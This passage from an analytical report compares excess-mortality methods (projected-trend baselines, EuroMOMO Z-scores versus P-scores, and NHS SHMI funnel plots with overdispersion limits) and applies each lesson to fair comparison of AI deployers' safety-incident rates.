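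Kandula, de Blasio and LeBlanc (2025), in *Real-time monitoring of excess mortality under a new endemic regime*, found the same weakness when they adapted the British model to other countries and kept the pandemic in the data. The single straight line sloped upwards over the whole period, so it overestimated deaths in the two or three years before the pandemic. They let the line bend at points an algorithm found in the data, and also tried a smooth curve, which performed somewhat better in tests on earlier years. AI deployers could place some of the bends in advance, because they know when they released a new model.

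The ONS took these options to an advisory panel in November 2024. *Excess deaths*, a 2025 blog post by Nafilyan, reports that the office then proposed to correct for public holidays, use finer age groups, express the uncertainty more fully and publish more detailed breakdowns. It decided against a longer window, and the carried-forward level is not among the proposals. The five-year window and the projected trend therefore stayed, along with the risk that the baseline absorbs a slow decline in health.

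### Whether the ranking of countries survives

A comparison of deployers may need only a reliable ranking, not the exact excess. Several teams have tested whether the ranking of countries depends on the baseline.

An average of past years distorts comparisons between countries most when their trends run in opposite directions. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) fitted a seasonal pattern and a straight line to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019. Russia's monthly deaths had been falling by about 2,300 a year, while weekly deaths in the United States had been rising by about 800 a year. A 2015–2019 average is centred on 2017, three years before the pandemic, so using it as the baseline would overstate expected deaths by about 7,000 a month in Russia and understate them by about 2,300 a week in the United States.

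Using a baseline that includes the trend, Karlinsky and Kobak estimated excess deaths by spring 2021 at 340 per 100,000 people in Russia and 190 in the United States. With the plain average as the baseline, the estimates would be roughly 270 and 240, and Russia's lead would shrink from nearly 80% to less than 20%.

Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, calculated 2020 excess mortality for 26 countries in 16 ways. They varied the method, the reference years, whether death rates were crude or age-standardised, and whether the data were weekly or monthly. Switching between weekly and monthly data made little difference. Adding a trend to an average of age-standardised rates raised the excess in every country, by 26 deaths per 100,000 in New Zealand and by about 130 in Lithuania, which moved from eleventh place to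 first. Most of the rankings were still very similar, with rank correlations above 0.9 (1 means an identical order), but a few countries can move a long way without lowering the correlation much.

*Robustness and bias of European excess death estimates in 2020* (Schöley, 2021) compared nine models for 20 European countries. All nine put the same five countries at the top (Poland, Spain, Belgium, Slovenia and the Czech Republic) and the same four at the bottom (Finland, Latvia, Denmark and Norway). Countries in between, such as Sweden, Hungary and Portugal, moved by more than five places from one model to another. The estimates for a given country typically differed by about five percentage points. A difference of that size hardly affects the rank of a country far ahead of the rest, but it can move a country in the middle by several places because the estimates there are close together.

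Schöley also tested the models by using each to predict deaths for most of a year before the pandemic from about seven years of earlier data, and repeated the test for five different periods. Two of the models with both a trend and a population offset had the least bias. For half of the countries, their average error in annual deaths was between −1% and 0.2%. Two other, more complex models with both features tended to predict too many deaths. Averaging past death rates also gave too many, because rates had been falling, while averaging past counts gave slightly too few.

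The average of past death counts had less bias than the average of past death rates, although it adjusts for less. Averaging counts ignores both the ageing of the population, which pushes deaths up, and falling risk, which pushes them down, so the two errors partly cancel. Averaging rates corrects only for ageing. Schöley concludes that an incomplete adjustment for trends can be worse than none. The same could happen with a chatbot that becomes safer as its use grows. Dividing incidents by conversations and then averaging the past rates would set the expected number too high, and the deployer would look better than it should. The errors in the raw counts can't be relied on to cancel, however, because use can grow much faster than safety improves.

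*Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* (Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis, 2023) uses the most baselines of the studies here and reports the most stable ranking. It covers 33 countries and uses every run of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019 as a baseline, 66 in all. The United States had the highest percentage excess for 2020–2021 in 50 of the 66 analyses, and South Korea had the lowest in 59. Six countries in the middle had average ranks between 16 and 20, with no clear order.

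The levels moved much more than the ranks. The following table sets the range of estimates for six countries beside the fall in their mortality before the pandemic:

| | Fall in mortality, 2009–10 to 2018–19 (percentage points) | Lowest excess, 2020–21 | Highest excess, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.6 | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Germany | 6.7 | −4.3% | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 8.5 | −1.2% | 10.1% |
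| Norway | 14.1 | −16.0% | −1.4% |
| Slovakia | 16.0 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| South Korea | 23.3 | −24.7% | −1.2% |

The choice of baseline years mattered more where mortality had fallen faster. Mortality fell in all 33 countries, so an older baseline raises expected deaths and lowers the excess in each of them. The countries' ranking by excess stays the same as long as these shifts are similar in size. However, none of the 66 baselines projects a trend. Projecting one would lower expected deaths, as it did for Lithuania, but by a different amount in each country.

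So the studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Changing which years are averaged shifts the estimates for most countries in the same direction, whereas adding a trend shifts each country's estimate according to its own history. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of measure, because Schöley and Levitt and colleagues rank countries by percentage excess and Nepomuceno and colleagues by deaths per 100,000.

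Levitt and colleagues deliberately left trends out. They argue that mortality need not keep falling, and that a country that does well can still show an excess if the baseline assumes a "stellar improvement". This is a fair objection to long extrapolations. But a plain average assumes that the improvement stopped somewhere in the middle of the reference period, and it predicted less accurately in Schöley's test.

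AI deployers probably differ more in their trends than countries do. One may have doubled its use in a year while another lost users, and a third may have replaced its model three times. A ranking based on average past incidents would mostly reflect these changes. An analyst who includes an offset and a trend for each deployer might identify the best and worst of a large group, but should expect the middle of the ranking to change with the choice of statistical model.

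### Norway in 2024: two baselines for two questions

The disagreement over Norway's deaths in 2024 involves the same choices. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which included 2023 in its baseline, had found about half as many excess deaths as White and colleagues. White and colleagues estimated 2,898 excess deaths by extending the 2010–2019 decline in mortality to 2023 and holding expected mortality level for 2024. Extending the decline through 2024 as well raises their estimate by about 750 deaths, to 3,650, or 9%.

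Knudsen and colleagues, writing for the institute, object that the level White and colleagues held constant was itself a prediction, so even the cautious version rests on data that end in 2019. That version assumes that the earlier decline would have continued for years and that only the pandemic interrupted it. Knudsen and colleagues also point out that the age-standardised death rate returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2023 and 2024. In their reply, White and colleagues accept this last point but argue that, after five decades of improvement, a return to the 2019 level means that progress has stalled.

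Both descriptions can be true of the same death rate. Klein (2026), in *Excess mortality is not self-interpreting*, explains the dispute by saying that the two sides use one name for different questions. The institute asks whether deaths in 2024 were unusual given recent experience, while White and colleagues ask whether mortality has returned to its pre-2020 path. A baseline that includes 2023 can answer only the first question, because it already contains much of the change White and colleagues are looking for.

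MojaNorwegia's *Record Number of Deaths in Norway. One Indicator Brings Optimism* reports that 45,040 people died in Norway in 2025, 798 more than in 2024, while the age-adjusted death rate fell. This fall is an improvement under either baseline, but it doesn't show whether the rate has returned to the old trend.

Klein recommends that agencies publish both estimates side by side, label each with its baseline, and issue a short notice whenever they change the model. Kandula and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring both for two or three years. The ONS considered publishing two estimates, one using the projected trend and one carrying the level forward, but decided against it. It feared that readers would not know which to use, or would choose the one that supported their argument.

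That concern is partly justified for a national statistic with a wide audience. It is weaker for AI incidents, because a deployer that publishes only one estimate can choose whichever baseline makes it look better. If a company compares each quarter with the one before, its harm rate could double over two years in steps of about 9%, each of which might fall within normal variation. A second baseline, fixed at the rate in a named quarter before the changes began, would show the doubling.

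## EuroMOMO: what Z-scores show and hide across countries

After choosing a baseline, an analyst still has to decide how to express the excess. During the pandemic, many comparisons of European countries relied on the monitoring network EuroMOMO, which publishes its national results only as Z-scores. In January 2024, The Portugal News (2024) reported that Portugal, with a score of 12.14, was the only member with a "very high excess", the label for scores between 10 and 15. That score depends partly on how many deaths Portugal normally has and how much that number fluctuates. It therefore can't show on its own that deaths had risen by a larger percentage in Portugal than anywhere else in the network, though a reader would probably conclude that they had.

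### From weekly deaths to a score

EuroMOMO's main purpose is to detect rises in mortality quickly. Its members count deaths from all causes, because causes of death take longer to register. Each country analyses its own data, corrects for deaths not yet registered and sends the results to a central hub. According to EuroMOMO's *Frequently asked questions about mortality monitoring*, the hub publishes them every Thursday, with data up to the previous Sunday. EuroMOMO's *Background Data* puts the population covered in December 2025 at about 396 million.

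EuroMOMO divides the excess by a standard deviation estimated from the same quiet spring and autumn weeks as the baseline, so an ordinary winter with influenza often scores above 2. According to EuroMOMO's *What is a z-score?*, the network also raises the counts to the power 2/3, which makes the distribution of Poisson counts more symmetrical. This transformation barely changes small scores, but it lowers the score by about 12% when deaths are twice the baseline. The calculations below omit it.

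EuroMOMO calls mortality "increased" when the score has been at least 2 for three consecutive weeks, and "substantially increased" when it has been at least 4 for three consecutive weeks. In normal conditions, a single week's score exceeds 2 about 2.5% of the time, so requiring three consecutive weeks filters out most chance peaks.

EuroMOMO had a practical reason to prefer Z-scores. *A pandemic primer on excess mortality statistics and their comparability across countries* (Aron, Muellbauer and colleagues, 2020) says that the network was "not permitted" to publish the number of excess deaths in individual countries. A P-score would have revealed that number. If a country's statistical office reports 15,000 deaths and the P-score is 50%, the baseline must be 10,000 and the excess 5,000. With a Z-score, the reader would also need the standard deviation, which EuroMOMO did not publish. A lack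 of timely population figures could explain why a network doesn't publish death rates, but not why it chooses Z-scores over P-scores, since neither uses population. An AI company could likewise publish Z-scores without revealing how many incidents it expects.

### Why large countries score higher

Suppose a country expects λ deaths in a week and an epidemic raises deaths by a proportion δ, so that δ = 0.2 means 20% more deaths. The excess is then δλ on average. Under the Poisson model the standard deviation is √λ, which gives an expected score of

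Z = δλ ÷ √λ = δ√λ

The same 20% excess gives a Z-score of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in a country that expects 100 deaths and 0.2 × 100 = 20 in one that expects 10,000. The first score is at the edge of the normal range, while the second is well into "extraordinarily high excess", the highest band The Portugal News lists.

Davies derives this relationship and rearranges it to show that δ is roughly Z ÷ √λ, so readers can't work out the percentage from the Z-score without knowing the size of the country. EuroMOMO presents Z-scores as a way to compare different populations, but Davies concludes that they hinder such comparisons and are "misleading and consequently worthless".

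### Variation that does not average out

Cold spells and small outbreaks cause shared swings in deaths, or common-cause variation, which does not average out as a population grows. If these swings move a country's expected deaths up and down by a typical proportion τ, they add τ²λ² to the Poisson variance of λ, and the expected score becomes

Z = δλ ÷ √(λ + τ²λ²)

In a small country the first term under the root dominates, and the score is still close to δ√λ. In a large country the second term dominates, and the score levels off at δ/τ. The two terms are equal when λ = 1/τ², which is 400 deaths a week if τ is 5%. For a 20% excess, the two formulas give:

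| Expected deaths per week | Z, Poisson only | Z, with τ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 63.2 | 4.0 |

Increasing expected deaths from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the score by ten under the Poisson model. With common-cause variation, the same increase only about doubles the score, and further increases hardly change it.

Davies allows for overdispersion by multiplying the standard deviation by a factor, but doesn't consider that the factor may grow with a country's population. The paper's measurements suggest it does. After removing epidemics and heat waves from daily deaths, Davies finds a standard deviation about 20% above the Poisson value in Belgium, 25% in England and Wales, and 65% in Germany. The populations increase in the same order, and common-cause variation would produce such a pattern.

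Aron and colleagues provide more direct evidence by correlating the Z-scores of the four UK nations over 100 spring and autumn weeks between 2015 and 2019. If deaths in the four nations were independent, the correlations would be near zero. England's scores correlated at 0.35 with Wales's, 0.33 with Scotland's and 0.30 with Northern Ireland's, so some shared factor was affecting deaths in all four.

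Their figures for the worst week of spring 2020 also allow a rough test of the two formulas. The last two columns of this table show the score each formula would give for the country's P-score and normal number of deaths:

| | Normal weekly deaths | Peak P-score | Actual peak Z | Z, Poisson only | Z, with τ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 301 | 56% | 9.4 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Wales | 661 | 77% | 19.5 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
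| Scotland | 1,100 | 80% | 15.8 | 26.5 | 18.8 |
| Belgium | 2,095 | 104% | 30.4 | 47.6 | 28.0 |
| Netherlands | 2,916 | 74% | 21.7 | 40.0 | 21.0 |
| Spain | 8,118 | 154% | 43.5 | 138.8 | 48.1 |
| England | 9,787 | 116% | 41.2 | 114.8 | 36.6 |
| France | 11,380 | 67% | 23.4 | 71.5 | 21.3 |

The Poisson formula works for the two smallest nations but gives about three times the actual score for the large countries. With common-cause variation of 3%, the formula comes within about 20% of every score, though the 3% was chosen to fit. The comparison is also inexact because the P-scores use a five-year average as the baseline while EuroMOMO uses its own, and because the British P-scores count deaths by date of registration. Still, the size effect among large countries is clearly much weaker than Davies's derivation implies.

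Dividing published Z-scores by the square root of population to correct them would therefore be a mistake, as Aron and colleagues warn. With τ = 5%, the countries expecting 100 and 10,000 deaths score 1.8 and 3.9 for the same 20% excess. Dividing by √λ turns these into 0.18 and 0.04, so the small country would appear more than four times as badly hit.

Z-scores have another distortion among large countries. Once the score has levelled off at δ/τ, it depends on how much the country's deaths vary in normal weeks. Suppose two countries each expect 10,000 deaths and have a 20% excess. If common causes usually move deaths by 5% in the first and 2% in the second, their Z-scores are 3.9 and 8.9.

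This would be a serious fault in a comparison of AI deployers. A company that updates its model often, with erratic effects on safety, will have a large τ. If its normal months vary by 10% and it expects 10,000 incidents, a 20% rise gives a Z-score of just under 2. A competitor with the same expected count, but whose normal months vary by 2%, would score 8.9 for the same rise. The first company would look better because its safety record had always been more erratic.

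### England and Spain in spring 2020

Z-scores and P-scores seem to rank England and Spain in opposite order. Aron and Muellbauer reported on the economics website VoxEU in May 2020 that England's peak Z-score of 42.8 was the highest of the 24 countries and regions in EuroMOMO. But the Health Foundation (2020) gives Spain the higher peak P-score, at 153% against 113% for England and Wales.

The contradiction disappears when the figures come from the same date. On 27 May, Spain added around 12,000 deaths to its records, going back to early March. The Z-scores in the VoxEU article date from before this revision, and the Health Foundation's P-scores from after it. The revision raised Spain's peak P-score by 40 percentage points, so Spain had been roughly level with England and Wales before it. The Z-scores changed too. In early May, *Measuring excess mortality* (Muellbauer and Aron, 2020) gave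 peaks of 39.7 for England and 34.7 for Spain. By 11 June, EuroMOMO's figures were 41.2 for England and 43.5 for Spain, so Spain had the higher peak on both measures.

The difference in geography matters less. EuroMOMO scores England separately, while the Health Foundation combines it with Wales. England accounts for about 94% of the two nations' normal deaths, so adding Wales only lowers the peak P-score from 116% to about 113%. Adjusting for age doesn't change the order either. The ONS found age-standardised peaks of 138.5% in Spain and 107.6% in England.

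The gap between the countries is still smaller in Z-scores than in P-scores. Spain's peak P-score was a third higher than England's, but its Z-score was only 6% higher. The two countries normally have similar numbers of deaths, so size can't explain this. England's weekly deaths probably varied less in normal times, though the different baselines and registration dates may also have contributed.

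The two measures do rank France and the Netherlands differently. Deaths in both countries peaked in the week ending 5 April, when the Netherlands had the higher P-score (74% against 67%) and France the higher Z-score (23.4 against 21.7). One table in Aron and colleagues' article swaps these Z-scores, but the weekly series shows the correct order. In the following week, the lower Z-score barely fell, like the Dutch P-score, while the higher one fell noticeably, like the French P-score. France normally has almost four times as many deaths as the Netherlands, and the formula with τ = 3% gives it a very slightly higher Z-score for that reason alone. But the gap between their Z-scores is small, and in the figures from early May the Netherlands had the higher Z-score as well.

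Italy looks like a clearer reversal, but its P-score and Z-score describe different populations. Its peak P-score of 85% was higher than those of France and the Netherlands, yet its Z-score was only 16.9. EuroMOMO's "Italy" consisted of 19 cities in 2020, according to *Real-time monitoring shows substantial excess all-cause mortality*, and its "Germany" of Berlin and the state of Hesse. Comparisons of AI deployers need the same check, since a company might report incidents from only one country or one product.

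### The case for P-scores

Aron and Muellbauer relied on Z-scores in early May 2020 because nothing else covered so many countries. In a later article, they and their colleagues wrote that Z-scores are, strictly speaking, not comparable across countries, and argued for P-scores instead. A P-score, such as "deaths were 50% above normal", is easy to understand, and anyone with the weekly deaths of earlier years can check it. It also compares each country with its own normal mortality, which already reflects its age structure, smoking, poverty and health service. Excess deaths per head lack this advantage, because older populations normally have more deaths and so tend to have more excess deaths per head when mortality rises.

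Perhaps the most important argument in practice is that a P-score can be calculated for a whole period. An analyst can add the excess deaths of eleven weeks and divide by the expected deaths of the same weeks. For the first wave this gives 55% for England and 54% for Spain, which are nearly equal because Spain's peak was higher but England's excess lasted longer.

Weekly Z-scores do not add up in this way. Suppose a country expects 100 deaths a week and has a 20% excess for ten weeks. Each week scores 2 under the Poisson model, and the scores sum to 20. But over the whole period the country had 200 more deaths than the expected 1,000. The standard deviation of that total is √1,000, or about 32, so the correct score is 6.3. If high weeks tend to follow high weeks, the correct score is lower still. *Longitudinal variability in mortality predicts COVID-19 deaths* adds up every weekly score above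 2 in the first 45 weeks of 2020 and treats the sum as a country's excess deaths. The sums track reported COVID-19 deaths fairly well (rank correlation 0.81), but like the weekly scores, they depend on a country's size. Larger size would raise a country's sums every year, so size alone may explain some of the correlation between one year's variability and another's.

Aron and colleagues ask EuroMOMO to publish P-scores alongside its Z-scores and to be more open about its methods. They concede that the rankings of the worst-hit countries by the two scores were quite similar in practice.

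### Z-scores as alarms

A health agency needs to know whether an excess in deaths is unusual for its country, and a P-score doesn't show this. Suppose deaths in one week are 10% above normal in both Northern Ireland and France, giving both a P-score of 10%, and common-cause variation is 3%. In Northern Ireland, that means about 30 extra deaths and a Z-score of 1.5, which happens regularly without any particular cause. In France, it means more than 1,100 extra deaths and a Z-score of 3.2, which would be very unusual in a normal week, so only France has a good reason to look for an explanation.

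The size effect is therefore useful in an alarm, because a large count gives stronger evidence that something has changed and the score rises with that evidence. The levelling-off is useful too, because it stops every small shared fluctuation from triggering an alarm in large countries. EuroMOMO built its system to raise alarms, and the three-week rule would make little sense if the main aim were to measure the size of an epidemic.

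Davies is right that the published scores can't show how much worse one country's epidemic was than another's, and the severity labels in the press encourage readers to misread them that way. With τ = 3%, a country with 300 expected deaths a week needs an excess of about 65% to reach "very high", while one with 10,000 needs only about 32%. But calling the scores "worthless" goes too far, because a country's size and normal variation change slowly, so its own scores rise and fall roughly in line with its percentage excess. Portugal's 12.14 could sensibly be compared with its scores in earlier winters.

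Davies also dismisses the power transformation as hardly worthwhile because even Northern Ireland, which Davies calls the smallest population in the network, has about 350 deaths a week. But EuroMOMO also monitors Malta and separate age groups, including children under 15, who have very few deaths. Correcting for skew makes more sense for these groups.

### Where P-scores mislead

Countries with the same rise in mortality at every age can have different P-scores. Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley (2024), in *Population age structure dependency of the excess mortality P-score*, show that the overall P-score is an average of the P-scores of the age groups, weighted by each group's share of expected deaths:

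P = Σ φₓπₓ

Here φₓ is the percentage excess at age x and πₓ is that age's share of expected deaths. Suppose an epidemic raises deaths by 10% among people under 65 and by 50% among older people. If older people account for 80% of a country's expected deaths, its P-score is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. If they account for half, the P-score is 30%. The difference disappears only when deaths rise by the same percentage at every age.

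To see how much this matters in Europe, Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley compared 25 countries in 2021, 2022 and 2023. For most pairs of countries, at least three-quarters of the difference in P-scores came from real differences in excess mortality within age groups. When they recalculated the scores with one standard distribution of deaths, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.92 to 0.99. They conclude that the choice of baseline affects the rankings far more.

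The result may not hold for a worldwide comparison, though, because European countries have similar age patterns of death. It also may not hold for heat waves or influenza, which affect age groups differently. The result depends on the choice of standard, too. When Ullrich-Kniffka and Schöley used an artificial standard with equal numbers of deaths at every age, the correlations fell to between 0.2 and 0.54.

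A single P-score can also hide differences between age groups. According to the ONS, Spain had the highest peak in excess mortality among people aged 65 and over in spring 2020, at 153%, while England had the highest among people under 65, at 69%. Any overall ranking of the two countries depends on how much weight it gives each age group.

P-scores are also noisy in small populations. Iceland was the main exception in the European comparison. Standardisation moved the 2021 P-score of Icelandic women by 9.6 percentage points because the country has too few deaths to give a stable age distribution. Before standardisation, the 95% interval for Icelandic women ran from about 5% below normal to 6% above it, while the interval for Polish women was about one percentage point wide.

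The standard deviation of a P-score in a normal period is roughly √(1/λ + τ²). With τ = 3%, that is 3% for a country expecting 10,000 deaths and 10% for one expecting 100. An AI deployer that expects four incidents a month will by chance record eight or more, a P-score of at least 100%, about one month in twenty. A league table of twenty such deployers would therefore have on average one score that high every month, usually from a different deployer each time. If a deployer expects no incidents, the P-score is undefined.

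The US National Center for Health Statistics uses a version of the P-score that measures deaths from the top of the normal range instead of the middle. This lowers England's peak from 116% to 108% and Northern Ireland's from 56% to 47%. The cut is proportionally larger for Northern Ireland, which has the smaller population. Aron and colleagues prefer the simple P-score with a margin of uncertainty beside it, which is easier to understand and keeps the size of the excess separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Statisticians who compare hospitals have developed other ways of handling small numbers, including control limits and shrinkage.

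The mix of harms could distort comparisons between AI deployers more than age distorts comparisons between European countries. Suppose incidents involving self-harm double at two chatbot deployers while all other kinds stay level. If self-harm normally makes up 10% of the first deployer's incidents and 50% of the second's, their P-scores are 10% and 50%. Companion apps and coding assistants probably differ at least this much in the harms they produce, so deployers would need to report each kind of incident separately. If they also published the expected number and standard deviation for each kind, readers could calculate both scores. They could use the Z-score to decide whether a month was unusual and the P-score, with its margin of uncertainty, to see how large the rise was.

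## Hospital death rates: fair comparison of large and small providers

An analyst can tell from a deployer's own past whether its incidents have risen, but not whether its system was dangerous to begin with. That requires a comparison with other deployers, some of them a hundred times larger or smaller. England's health service has compared its hospitals since 2011 using the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI). The indicator covers NHS trusts, public organisations that each run one or more hospitals. It compares each trust's deaths with the number expected from the national average.

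The August edition of NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers patients discharged between April 2025 and March 2026. The 118 trusts had about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths, either in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. NHS England calls a high result a "smoke alarm" that needs further investigation, and warns against immediately reading it as poor performance.

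### Observed over expected deaths

A trust's SHMI is its observed deaths divided by its expected deaths, so a value of 1.2 means 20% more deaths than expected. It equals a P-score plus 1, except that the baseline comes from other hospitals instead of the trust's own past.

To find the expected number, statisticians first estimate how likely each kind of patient is to die. NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026) describes 144 models, one for each group of diagnoses, fitted to three years of national data. The models adjust for age, sex, the method and month of admission, the year, and the patient's other illnesses. *Indicator Specification* (2015), from HSCIC, the agency then in charge of the indicator, sets out the full method. Statisticians use logistic regression to turn such characteristics into a probability of death for each patient, then add up the probabilities for all of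 a trust's patients in one year. In an example from *Stafford Hospital*, in the statistics magazine Significance, if 30% of men over 90 who arrive as emergencies with a stroke and no other illness die, a trust that admits 100 of them should expect 30 deaths among them.

The adjustment makes a large difference. In the data behind *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), 5.5% of emergency patients died, compared with 0.8% of patients with planned admissions. A hospital that took only emergencies would therefore have about seven times the death rate of one that took only planned admissions, even with equally good care. The paper's model accounted for 81% of the variation in mortality between hospitals.

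An analyst of AI incidents could adjust for kinds of conversation as the NHS adjusts for kinds of patient. Suppose companionship chats lead to 50 incidents per million on average, and coding chats lead to 1 per million. A deployer with 2 million companionship chats and 10 million coding chats should then expect 110 incidents.

Even after this adjustment, one trust's ratio is not strictly comparable with another's. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* tells users not to rank trusts by it. One reason is that each ratio depends on the trust's own mix of patients, much as a P-score depends on a country's mix of ages. Suppose that nationally 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die, while two hospitals, X and Y, both lose 1% of their low-risk patients and 12% of their high-risk patients:

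| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 9,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 280 | 0.75 |
| Hospital Y | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,090 | 920 | 1.18 |

X looks 25% better than average and Y 18% worse, although any given patient would be equally likely to survive at either. An analyst could avoid this by applying each hospital's death rates to one common mix of patients, but a small hospital has too few patients of each kind for its rates to be stable.

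### The funnel plot

Chance also distorts rankings. Suppose twenty AI deployers are all as safe as the benchmark, but ten expect 10 incidents a year and ten expect 1,000. The standard deviation of their ratios would be 32% for the small deployers and 3% for the large ones, so a league table would have small deployers at both ends and large ones in the middle.

In 2005 the British statistician David Spiegelhalter published two papers on comparisons of this kind. The first recommends the funnel plot, in which each hospital is a point. As *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* explains, the vertical axis gives the ratio and the horizontal axis a measure of size, commonly the expected number of events. A horizontal line marks the benchmark, and control limits on either side of it show how far a ratio might stray by chance. For E expected events, the Poisson model gives limits of roughly

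1 ± z ÷ √E

where z is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. With 100 expected deaths, the 95% limits are about 0.80 and 1.20. With 10,000 they are 0.98 and 1.02, so the limits close in from left to right like a funnel. A hospital outside the 95% limits deserves a closer look, and one outside the 99.8% limits is a cause for alarm. The plot has no first or last place, so it doesn't invite readers to make much of the difference between the 40th hospital and the 60th.

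The wide limits on the left protect small organisations from false accusations, but they also miss dangerous ones. A deployer with 10 expected incidents whose system is 50% more harmful than the benchmark has only about a one-in-four chance of crossing the upper 95% limit in a given year.

A regulator that watches many indicators will get many false alarms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 indicators for excess mortality. With 95% limits, about 5,000 of them would look too high by chance even if every hospital were average.

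### Limits that allow for overdispersion

Spiegelhalter's second paper deals with large hospitals, which sit on the right-hand side of the funnel. When he plotted the share of patients readmitted within 30 days of leaving English hospitals, most hospitals lay outside the 99.8% limits. Calling most hospitals abnormal makes little sense. The limits allowed only for chance, which hardly affects a large hospital's rate, so they flagged differences too small to matter. Many minor differences in patients and local circumstances can produce such gaps even when no hospital provides poor care.

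An analyst can respond by dropping the indicator, improving the adjustment or comparing only similar hospitals. Spiegelhalter grouped the hospitals by type, but this barely reduced the problem. He also tried widening the limits by the same factor at every size, much as Davies did for countries, but those limits still get closer to the benchmark as hospital size increases. He prefers to assume that hospitals' true rates differ by a typical proportion τ even when nothing is wrong. This adds the same common-cause term as in the formula for EuroMOMO's Z-scores, but τ now describes the usual spread between organisations instead of variation over time within one country.

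The NHS uses this approach for the SHMI. Its 95% limits are

exp(±1.96 × √(1/E + τ²))

The term 1/E shrinks as a trust grows, but τ² does not. As REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes, the limits therefore stop narrowing and run almost parallel. Suppose τ is 6%:

| Expected deaths | Limits for chance alone | Limits with τ = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82–1.22 | 0.80–1.26 |
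| 2,400 (about the average for a trust) | 0.96–1.04 | 0.88–1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.89–1.13 |

The correction hardly affects a small hospital, but at an average trust it makes the range about three times as wide.

The 2015 specification estimates τ from the trusts themselves:

1. Calculate a score for each trust, √E × log(SHMI), which measures its distance from the benchmark in Poisson standard deviations.
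2. Discard the top and bottom 10% of the scores, so that the worst and best trusts don't widen the limits that are supposed to catch them.
3. Take the average of the squared scores that remain, φ. If only chance were at work and nothing had been discarded, φ would be about 1.
4. Calculate τ² = (Nφ − (N − 1)) ÷ (ΣE − ΣE²/ΣE), where N is the number of trusts left and the sums run over those trusts.

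When the NHS first published the SHMI in October 2011, it gave results for both kinds of limit. According to the government's press release, *New hospital mortality indicator to improve measurement of patient safety*, the more sensitive limits, the 99.8% Poisson limits, put 36 of 147 trusts above the expected range and 32 below it. These limits should usually flag no trusts if chance is the only cause of variation. The 95% limits adjusted for overdispersion put 14 trusts above the range and 14 below. The NHS stopped using the Poisson limits for its bandings in January 2012.

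The number of flagged trusts is a poor guide to how many hospitals are unsafe. If the scores follow a normal curve, the middle 80% have a standard deviation about two-thirds as large as the full set's. Limits calculated from them would leave about 20% of trusts outside, instead of the 5% their name suggests. The actual share was 19% in 2011 and 16% in August 2026. The number also would not fall if every trust halved its death rate, because the national average would halve too.

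Chance alone does not explain which trusts are flagged, though. Of the 11 trusts flagged as high in August 2026, 5 had also been high a year earlier, and 7 of the 8 flagged as low had also been low. If only chance decided which trusts crossed the limits, there would be about one repeat in each group. The flagged trusts probably differ from the rest in some lasting way, which could be their care, their patients or their record-keeping.

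A hospital's label can depend on which limits are used. Oxford University Hospitals' *Learning From Deaths Report* (2026) gives the trust's SHMI as 0.89, or 11% below average, with the label "as expected". The trust's score on a second indicator, the HSMR+, was 92 against an average of 100, with an interval of 87.7 to 96.5 and the label "lower than expected". The trust therefore got the better label on the indicator where it was closer to average. The indicators are not identical and the periods differ by three months, but the limits are probably the main reason. The HSMR+ interval is about as narrow as chance alone would make it, whereas the SHMI of 0.89 is just inside limits like those in the table.

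Spiegelhalter's second paper also offers some support for Mengesha and colleagues' preference for trends over levels. Teenage pregnancy rates differed between English health authorities by far more than chance would explain, but the changes in those rates did not.

### Poor care and poor records

Adjusting for patients' illnesses can hide poor care. If a patient caught pneumonia on the ward and died, a model that treated the pneumonia as present on arrival would raise the number of expected deaths and make the hospital's care look better than it was. The 2015 specification reduces this risk by taking diagnoses from the first part of the stay, and from the second part only if the first records just a symptom.

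Adjusting for palliative care carries the same danger, because hospitals decide which patients to record as palliative and could use this to raise their own expected deaths. Diss Express' *Norfolk NHS trust has highest mortality rate in the country* quotes a trust as saying that more than half of its deaths were palliative cases, compared with 39% nationally, and that its SHMI was within the expected range after adjusting for this. The trust may have been right, but NHS England leaves both palliative care and local deprivation out of the model and publishes figures on them beside the SHMI. Leaving out deprivation matters little, since the 2012 study found that adjusting for it barely changed hospitals' relative results.

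This question is harder for AI deployers. A company that designs a companion app to attract lonely teenagers is partly responsible for having vulnerable users, and adjusting for age would excuse it. Publishing the ratio with and without the adjustment would at least show how much a deployer's record depends on whom it serves.

Wide limits can also hide poor care. *Significance* objects that by using them the NHS implicitly accepts that similar patients will fare differently at different trusts. According to its article, however, a method that put more than a handful of trusts under suspicion would probably have little credibility within the NHS, and the narrower Poisson limits are useful for showing how large the differences are. It seems sensible to use the wide limits to decide where to send inspectors first, and the narrow ones to show how far the country is from uniform care.

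Hospitals whose death rates stay within the limits may escape attention. Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013) point out that using hospital mortality ratios as a screening test leads to scrutiny of the hospitals that fail and none of those that pass. NHS England warns that an "as expected" result does not prove good care, but that warning does not prompt anyone to investigate.

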